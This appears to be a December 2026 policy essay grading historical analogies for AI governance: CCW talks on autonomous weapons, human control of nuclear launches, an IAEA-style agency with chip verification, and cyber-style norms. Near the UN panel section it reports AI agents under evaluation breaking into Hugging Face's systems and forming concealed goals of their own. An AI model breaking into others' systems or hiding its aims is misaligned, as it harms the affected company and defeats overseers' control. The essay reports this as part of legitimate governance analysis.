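The renewed ban on dropping explosives from balloons achieved little because several major powers stayed out. UK Parliament's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* lists Britain and the United States but not Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia or France, which had ratified the first ban. The renewed ban also applied only in wars between its parties, and only until an outside country joined the fighting. Italy didn't violate it when one of its pilots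 dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and neither did Germany when its airships bombed British towns in 1915.

Allen and Chan were right that the ban didn't prevent air war, but the corrected history suggests a more specific lesson. Many governments were willing to give up aerial bombing, while the powers most likely to bomb one another mostly were not. Those powers may well have stayed out because they expected aircraft to be useful, which is close to Allen and Chan's point. Still, a diplomat can more easily find out which states are willing to join a treaty than whether a technology is "irresistible".

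### Maas's lessons from nuclear weapons

Two of Maas's three lessons are hopeful. One is that institutions built around a norm can slow the spread of a weapon. The main nuclear example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A government that joined the treaty and later wanted a bomb had to deceive inspectors or openly withdraw, and either could alarm its neighbours.

The other hopeful lesson is that expert groups, which Maas calls "epistemic communities", can get arms control started. In the 1960s, for instance, American scientists argued that missile defences would only push the other side to build more missiles. Some of them made this argument to Soviet colleagues at private meetings, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences.

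In the third lesson, Maas expected many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures in complicated systems whose parts affect one another faster than operators can follow. Such failures can happen without any single part failing badly. In 1979, for example, someone loaded a training exercise into the American missile warning system, and officers saw what looked like a full Soviet attack until they checked other sensors. Maas concluded that promises of "meaningful human control" over military AI are largely inadequate.

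This warning strengthens the case for limiting military AI, but it also casts doubt on the most popular proposal, a treaty requiring that a person control each use of force. If Maas is right, an army could obey that rule and still have the accident.

### Twelve years of talks

States began talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The convention was a reasonable place to start because in 1995 it had banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army regularly used them, and that ban has worked well so far.

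Progress was slow. The first meetings were informal, and a formal group of government experts started work in 2017. It adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019. A review conference in 2021 couldn't agree to open treaty negotiations. In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind. From 2024 the Dutch chair circulated a draft that delegations revised at each session.

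Support for the draft grew quickly in 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 46 states ready to negotiate from it at the end of 2025 and 76 by 4 September 2026. Seventy of the 76 belonged to the convention, a majority of its 128 parties.

The number of states that wanted a binding treaty depends on when and how one counts. Automated Decision Research, part of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, lists 130 that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. Halfway through the November 2026 conference, the campaign counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign wants a treaty, but its lower figure is consistent with the "nearly 100 countries" in a Swiss news report that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.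 The lower figure is the better measure of support at the conference.

### How the word "negotiate" disappeared

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) came to the conference with a plan for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject.

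The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block any text. Russia used this power on the first morning to hold up the agenda. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the proposal then shrank. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the successive wordings are easy to compare.

| Time | What the experts would do |
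|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", its legal force left open |
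| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The majority made nearly all the concessions because it had more to lose from a deadlock. The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, so without a new one the work would have stopped in this forum, and Russia seemed content with that. Countries that wanted a treaty therefore had to choose between a mandate weak enough for Russia to accept and no mandate. If the convention decided by majority vote, the 70 parties that backed the draft text in September could have opened negotiations without Russia.

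Officials who had worked for an agreement defended the result. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see it less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

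They have a small point, since the experts previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and must now write the instrument itself. But it needn't contain any legal obligations, and any party can block it again in 2028. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites the Guardian's observation that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its last new protocol, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

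### What Russia, the United States and China wanted

Russia objected to any negotiations. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to them. Russia has argued for years that existing humanitarian law, which forbids attacks on civilians, covers autonomous weapons well enough.

The United States also opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold describes American and Russian delegates gradually weakening the text together, as they had with the experts' report in September. American officials have argued that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by hitting targets more accurately. Crozier made much the same argument about aircraft in 1899.

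China's position has been harder to determine. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined them very narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China little. According to accounts of the final night in November, Russia and the United States were the main objectors. While they were blocking a treaty, China didn't have to show whether it would accept one with broader limits.

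### Could willing states write their own treaty?

Supporters of a treaty can avoid the consensus rule by negotiating outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW tightened its rules on landmines but didn't ban them, and Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban among themselves. They signed it in Ottawa 14 months later. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many don't explode until a civilian picks them up. When CCW talks on these weapons stalled in 2006, Norway started a similar process, and governments signed a treaty in 2008.

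About 160 states now belong to the landmine treaty, and more than 110 belong to the cluster munitions treaty. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. This resembles the membership problem of 1907, but the modern bans did much better. Parties to the landmine treaty destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal mine trade almost vanished. Even the United States used hardly any mines for decades after 1991.

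The war in Ukraine showed the limits of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Russia laid mines on a huge scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A ban that the major powers have not joined can make a weapon disreputable and scarce in peacetime, but countries that feel threatened may want it back.

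Autonomous weapons are probably harder to limit. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the feasibility of arms control depends partly on whether countries can be clear about how much restraint they want. A ban on anti-personnel mines is very clear, but a rule requiring enough human control leaves governments to argue about what is enough. Inspectors can count mines, but they would learn little from looking at a drone, because a software update might turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

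Autonomy is also more useful to a major power than landmines were. When an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the pilot loses control, and the drone can finish its mission only if it can find the target itself. Activists quoted by ABC News say armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. If so, there is still some time to stigmatize these weapons before armies depend on them. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded before armies depended on those, but armies had much less use for them.

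By early December 2026 no government appeared to have opened a separate treaty process. Løvold argues that serious states will now have to look beyond the CCW. They could go to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote and held consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, or start their own talks, as Canada did for the Ottawa treaty. But all of them have just accepted two more years of work in Geneva, which gives hesitant governments an excuse to wait. A late start wouldn't rule out separate talks, since the Ottawa treaty took so little time.

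### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

States have come closest to agreeing on the narrow limit that Allen and Chan proposed. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this as evidence that even these rivals share an interest in avoiding an unintended war.

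The agreement between the United States and China was a political statement, not a treaty. It didn't define human control or provide for inspections, and it didn't include Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Biden left office two months after the agreement, and the two countries had not made it a treaty by December 2026.

The agreement may also have been easy to make. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to machines anyway. Soviet history mostly supports this. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders. Its designers considered making it fully automatic, but the version they built left the final step to officers in a bunker. If two governments promise not to do something neither wants to do, their promise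 is weak evidence that they could give up a weapon they value.

The greater danger may come before the launch decision. AI Frontiers lists arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as ways AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war. If an AI system that sorts radar data warned a president that missiles would land in ten minutes, the president would still control the launch, as the Biden-Xi statement requires, but would have almost no time to check whether the system was wrong. This is the most dangerous form of the problem Maas raised about human control.

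A treaty covering warning systems would be very hard to check, since no government will let a rival inspect the software in its nuclear command centres. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) therefore recommends that governments manage the risk by setting their own limits. This is practical because a country that makes its own false alarms less likely is safer even if its rival does nothing, whereas a country that gives up autonomous drones may lose battles to one that keeps them.

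### Grading the claims

| Claim | Grade by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outright bans on military AI are unrealistic (Allen and Chan) | Held | Twelve years of talks have produced no binding limit |
| Preventing wider military use is likely impossible (Allen and Chan) | Held | Armed forces have expanded their use of AI, including to find targets |
| Arms races can be managed (Allen and Chan) | Not yet tested | No agreement has yet had to hold back an AI weapon that a major power wanted |
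| Institutions built around norms can slow the spread of military AI (Maas) | Not yet tested | States have issued voluntary declarations but built no such institution |
| Expert communities can help bring about arms control (Maas) | Held in part | Experts helped put the subject on the agenda, but states have not agreed on limits |
| Military AI will stay accident-prone despite human control (Maas) | Held in part | The strike on a school in Minab fits, but its causes are still in dispute |
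| States can keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions (Allen and Chan) | Held in part | The United States and China agreed in principle, without any means of checking |

Allen and Chan's pessimism has proved the most accurate, but this is only modest evidence that the 1899 Hague declaration was a useful precedent. By 2017 the Geneva talks had gone on for three years without getting near a treaty, so someone who had never heard of the declaration would also have expected them to fail.

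Maas's hopeful claims were about what is possible, so one failed negotiation can't refute them. Of the grades given here, the one for the role of experts is the most generous. Thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and scientists were still lobbying in Geneva in 2026. The nuclear scientists of the 1960s had an advantage that these scientists lacked, because both superpowers came to believe that limits on missile defences would serve their own interests.

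If willing states do write their own treaty, the number of signatures will be a poor measure of its success. Allen and Chan would still be right if the United States, Russia and China stayed outside and deployed the weapons anyway, but not if the treaty led them to hold back, as the landmine ban did to some extent.

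## Did an international agency for AI appear, on the model of nuclear or climate bodies?

A body closer to the climate model appeared, but no agency on the nuclear model did. The United Nations now has a panel of 40 experts who summarise research on AI for governments, which don't have to act on the panel's findings. By December 2026, no international body had the right to enter a data centre and check what was running there.

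The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works like an auditor. A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and where. Inspectors weigh the material, take samples, fit seals and cameras, and compare the results with the plant's records. If 100 kilograms of plutonium went in and 90 came out, somebody has to account for the missing ten, which would be enough for a bomb. Their findings go to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a breach to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency can't punish anyone itself. It is also better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones. An exiled opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002.

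Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) read published research, judge how strong the evidence is, and write reports. The panel has no inspectors and does not regulate anyone. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, and a full cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Approval is slow, but governments find it harder to dismiss a sentence they have accepted. The first IPCC report came out in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later.

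### The Baruch Plan

The plan the United States took to the UN in 1946 was much more ambitious than the IAEA. That March, consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer advised the State Department that inspections would not be enough. They wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread these plants among many countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

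Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the US plan for international control of atomic energy, made its terms tougher. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), his version barred countries from using their Security Council veto to block punishment for a violation. It also required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end. The United States could therefore learn Soviet secrets and then walk away, having given up very little.

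The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied with a plan that put American disarmament first. It called for states to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and preserved the veto. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe drew nine lessons from this history. One is that a frightening technology can turn proposals that would normally look naive into official policy. But support for these proposals may be shallow. Baruch's team wanted international control only if the United States made no large concessions, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

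Another lesson of the Baruch Plan is that even good diplomacy may fail. Inspections of Soviet sites thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better-informed policymakers probably couldn't have saved the plan.

American overconfidence made a nuclear agreement harder to reach. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore quickly. Many officials expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to trade it away. An American president who thought export controls on chips had secured a long lead in AI would likewise see little reason to make concessions.

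Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that AI differs from nuclear technology in many ways. Some of the differences they list, such as the role of private companies, make agreement on AI look harder. They also thought great-power relations were much less zero-sum in 2021 than in 1946. That view was more plausible before the United States began restricting China's supply of AI chips.

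### From OpenAI's post to the UN

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for "something like an IAEA" and thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make such an agency workable. Under their proposal, companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the rules the agency might one day impose, and individual countries could then enforce them. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

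António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA in June 2023, but said that only member states could create one. Later that year he set up an advisory body on AI. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025) recounts that the body recommended a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue. The body left an agency with enforcement powers to be considered later if the risks grew.

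In late 2026, people were still arguing about an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the chemical weapons inspectorate, published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), which cites the control of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as evidence that governments can control AI too. But Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru, in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), that such an agency was unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control.

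### Why critics said the model would not transfer

Kozyulin's objection is old. Hatz found it in her review of the nuclear comparison, along with objections about private companies and disagreement over the risks.

The IAEA's accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium can't be in two places. If someone copies a trained model to another computer, the original is still there, and an inspector who checks the first data centre will find nothing missing. Two programs can also look much the same to an outsider even though one is far more dangerous.

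The objection about private companies is weaker. Companies own most of the world's chemical plants, yet the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can inspect them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one government can request an inspection of a site in another country at about 12 hours' notice, and the other country can't refuse. Confidentiality can still be an obstacle, however. Wasil and colleagues note that in 2001 the United States rejected a plan for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons, partly to protect companies' trade secrets.

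Disagreement about the danger is probably the hardest problem. After Hiroshima, everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do, but governments don't agree on which AI risks are real, let alone on who should deal with them. In February 2026 the American representative at the UN called even the new scientific research panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States is therefore unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

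### Could inspectors check chips instead?

Mauricio Baker answered the objection about software in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and very few factories can make them. Inspectors could track the chips and check how developers had used them, instead of finding every copy of a program. Baker compared this task with verifying three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that it could be made no harder than the problems states had already managed there, but only if governments prepared well in advance. They would need a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system, set up early, that they could complete quickly once they had the political will.

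Yonadav Shavit had proposed one way to do this earlier in 2023. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. An inspector would choose some chips, read their fingerprints, and ask the developer for training records that reproduced them. If the developer had trained a model in secret, some fingerprints would match no declared record.

A treaty would also need a threshold above which training runs receive closer scrutiny. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 operations as a common starting point. An Nvidia H200 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, about 3,200 H200s could reach the threshold in 90 days. They would draw about 5 megawatts, roughly half a percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. A satellite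 would be unlikely to pick out the building that housed them, so inspectors would have to know where the chips were.

Nobody has a complete list of the chips, though, so an inspectorate would start with an unreliable inventory. Smugglers have probably moved many Nvidia chips into China, and Huawei makes its own. The threshold would also need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power.

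Work on verification in 2025 and 2026 produced mostly plans. In 2025, Baker and four colleagues published a more detailed plan with six ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices, and programmes for whistle-blowers. Many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global "pause button" that would stop very large training runs, but they too concede that some of its mechanisms, especially the hardware changes, are not ready. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, includes a verification plan as one of several long supplements.

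Nvidia took the most practical step in late 2025, when it built optional software that lets customers check where their chips are. Knowing a chip's location would help against smuggling, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing. No group of governments appears to have started the early inspection system that Baker recommended.

### What governments built instead

The first international assessment of AI risks, the International AI Safety Report, came from outside the UN. About 30 countries backed it after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, chairs it, and the British government provides the staff. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well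 the safeguards work, but doesn't recommend policies.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets three-year terms for the panel's 40 members and calls for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel may not study military uses of AI, which are the ones that most resemble the IAEA's subject.

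The Secretary-General chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, so the panel is not fully independent of industry.

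The panel has no budget comparable to that of an inspectorate such as the IAEA, whose regular budget is more than €400 million a year. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited public donations. At the time, he was proposing to cut the UN's 2026 budget by $577 million, or 15%, according to the United Nations.

Even so, the panel wrote its first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and published it on 1 July. The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, and that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The International AI Safety Report had already described the same dilemma, which is unsurprising since Bengio leads both.

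An AI panel can't work at the climate panel's pace. The UN experts found that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, complexity would grow between threefold and eightfold in a year and more than a thousandfold over a six-year IPCC cycle, so the report would describe systems that nobody used any more.

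The AI panel works quickly partly because it does not need government approval. Its scientists can therefore publish findings that governments dislike, but no government has to endorse those findings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries had wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any such role.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the new panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. The objection applies less to the panel's first short brief, released in September, which examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel said in its announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026),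 that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

Governments discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. The first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, ended with calls for inclusive and beneficial governance. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the meeting could not make binding decisions, and that its chairs' summary has less political weight because governments did not negotiate it. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027, when the chairs are supposed to seek agreement on common priorities.

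### Did a shock, a treaty or a bargain come first?

Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements on weapons and dual-use technologies. They focused mostly on how the agreements work, but the agreements' history also helps show what made inspections possible.

| Agreement | Inspections | Recent shock | Treaty | Bargain between leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | Yes | No; Hiroshima was 12 years earlier | Yes | Yes |
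| START nuclear arms treaties, from 1991 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Yes | Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s | Yes | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports, 1996 | No | Discovery of Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991 | No | Informal |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each agreement with inspections had a treaty and a bargain between Washington and Moscow. The Biological Weapons Convention had both but no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff that came to light only after scientists defected. The Baruch Plan followed a greater shock than any of the agreements did, the atomic bombings of Japan, but failed because the two governments struck no bargain. Five agreements are too few to prove a rule, especially since all five were successfully concluded, but they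 suggest that waiting for an AI disaster is a poor way to get inspectors.

AI has had small shocks, such as the breach at Hugging Face, which alarmed the UN panel and helped inspire the bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. But the breach killed nobody and did not persuade the US government to accept international control. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national security, and provides for no inspectors.

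AI most clearly lacks a bargain between the United States and China. The two governments have agreed that humans should control nuclear launches, but they have not agreed on how to restrain AI development. The United States voted against the UN panel, while China supported it and wanted it to focus on helping poorer countries build their own AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. Hatz cites Boudreaux's view that a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would mean and see a benefit in restraint.

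Even with a bargain, copying the IAEA exactly would leave a serious gap. The Security Council enforces the agency's findings, and the United States and China can both veto its decisions. An AI agency might therefore catch either of the two leading AI powers cheating and be unable to act. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch worried too much about the veto, because if a great power broke such an agreement, the only real sanction would be the threat of war. This makes early detection more valuable, since it would give the other side time to respond. Bargains can also end, as the last START treaty did when it expired in February 2026, after Russia had stopped allowing inspections.

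### Grading the two models

The inspection model's grade is "not yet tested," because OpenAI set no date for the agency it recommended and nobody has built one. The critics were right about the politics, but their technical objection remains open because nobody has tried Baker's chip inspections under a treaty. The grade offers supporters of an agency little comfort, since three and a half years after OpenAI's post, governments haven't begun negotiating one.

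AI governance has partly followed the model of the IPCC, which assesses climate research for governments. France and Canada proposed an AI panel on that model in 2018, but it became a looser partnership. The UN panel is much closer to the original idea and has already produced a report and a brief. But it lacks the government approval that gives IPCC summaries much of their weight, and there is little evidence so far that it has changed any country's policy. Predicting such a panel took little historical insight, because scientific advice costs little and the UN often creates advisory bodies. A better test will come after the General Assembly's next review, due in its 2027–28 session, when governments may decide whether to continue the panel.

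## Did AI norms develop the way cyber norms did?

AI norms at first developed much faster than cyber norms. Governments took 17 years to go from the first UN proposal on cybersecurity to an agreed list of norms, whereas more than 50 of them endorsed principles for military AI at the first summit on the subject, in 2023. Since then, support for the military principles has fallen. The principles for civilian AI have gained signatures but lost much of their content about danger.

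### How governments agreed on cyber norms

Russia put cybersecurity on the UN's agenda in 1998, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* (ICT is information and communications technology). The UN then convened small groups of experts chosen by governments. The first met in 2004 and couldn't agree on a report. ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* records that the next three groups agreed on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. The 2013 group accepted that international law, and especially the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace.

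Savage's *2015 GGE Norms* lists the 20 countries with experts in the 2015 group, including the United States, Russia and China. The group recommended eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, governments should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer breaches. They should also help other countries investigate attacks and not knowingly let attackers use their territory.

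The next group had to work out how international law applied, and in 2017 it failed. The Cipher Brief describes disputes over the right of self-defence and over "countermeasures", normally illegal steps a state may take in response to another state's illegal act. These questions mattered most to a government planning or expecting an attack, and the 2015 experts had agreed partly by leaving them vague. ECFR's *The UN GGE is dead* concluded that the expert groups had failed to make rules binding or to punish violations, and governments should build norms from the bottom up instead.

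The UN process survived by splitting in two in 2018, when the General Assembly passed an American resolution setting up another expert group and a Russian one setting up a working group open to every UN member. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021, and because every country could join the open group, the eleven norms then had the support of the whole UN. A second open group met until July 2025, when it agreed to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism.

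The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that to reach this last agreement, negotiators dropped a checklist meant to help governments carry out the norms, along with some earlier language on international law. When the Global Mechanism first met in March 2026, Russia began by disputing how the UN had chosen the chair, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Diplomats now had a permanent forum for discussing cyber norms, but they hadn't added any to the existing eleven.

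### Did governments obey the cyber norms?

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all countries to follow the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, including NotPetya. That malicious program spread around the world in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Russia denies responsibility.

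Other powers have also tested the norm against damaging infrastructure. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had spent at least five years inside the networks of some energy, water and transport operators, apparently so they could disrupt those services in a crisis. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States was placing potentially damaging code in Russia's power grid. Hiding in a network doesn't damage it, so neither case clearly breaks the norm, though neither suggests much respect for it.

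That norm also has a large loophole, because it covers only attacks that violate a country's obligations under international law. A government that considers its attack lawful can say it complied. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 countries had published their views on what international law requires in cyberspace by October 2026.

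The norms may still have prevented some attacks, since nobody can count any operations that governments called off. They also give victims a shared standard to appeal to. In 2021, the European Union cited them when it complained about hackers operating from China who had broken into Microsoft email servers.

Some of the best evidence that a cyber promise changed behaviour comes from outside the UN. In September 2015, under threat of American sanctions, Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither country would steal trade secrets by hacking. The security firm FireEye found far fewer Chinese break-ins by 2016, but the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. This record fits well with what CNAS (2022) argues, that norms have a limited effect on behaviour when core interests are at stake.

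### What the comparison predicted for AI

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who had worked at the US National Security Council, made the clearest forecast. She published it in January 2023, before any of the AI summits, in the Lieber Institute's *The Hurdles to International Regulation of AI Tools*. She thought the nuclear comparison was flawed because the danger from military AI seemed less tangible, the leading countries saw their positions as different, and they kept their AI tools secret. Hostile cyber operations have the same features.

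Deeks expected no binding global agreement on autonomous weapons without a major crisis. She thought countries might agree on the basics of how existing law applied but would dispute the details. Close allies could set useful limits among themselves, and the major powers might agree on something very narrow, such as nuclear command, but she expected governments to act mostly on their own. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, a summary of her longer paper, Deeks (2023) predicted that like-minded countries would use espionage, sanctions and prosecutions against what they saw as misuse by their adversaries, which suggests she did not expect everyone to comply.

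Others were more hopeful about voluntary texts. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, called an American declaration on military AI a crucial step towards international standards. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) counts at least seven international initiatives on military AI, which could mean healthy interest or a lot of duplicated work.

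The cyber precedent suggests that governments will agree on broad principles, add detail slowly, and often ignore the resulting norms. Deeks's forecast supports the expectations that governments will agree on broad principles and often ignore the norms. The expectation that detail will come slowly is based more on the history of cyber norms, in which experts first agreed that law applied and only later listed particular things governments should not do.

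### Who endorsed the AI texts

Governments have discussed AI norms at two series of summits. The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) series began in The Hague in February 2023, and a series on civilian AI began at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. Seoul hosted a summit in each series. The United States also launched its own Political Declaration on military AI in 2023.

| Text | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
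|---|---|---|---|
| **Military** | | | |
| The Hague, Call to Action, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Seoul, Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |
| **Civilian** | | | |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | No |
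| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 90, including international organisations | Yes | Yes |

Thirty-five of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed its declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40, and the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* now lists 45. Even 45 is well below the figure for Seoul.

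American policy probably explains some of the fall. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reports that delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Deeks's forecast about close allies fitted the Political Declaration well in 2023, when most of the endorsers were American partners, but it fits the 2026 text less well, because many of those partners signed it even though Washington rejected it.

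In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued that a norm rarely starts to spread on its own until about a third of the world's countries have adopted it, and that it also needs the countries without which it would make little sense. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64. The Seoul military text came close to that, but fewer than a quarter of UN members have backed the A Coruña text, and neither of the two countries that matter most for military AI is among them.

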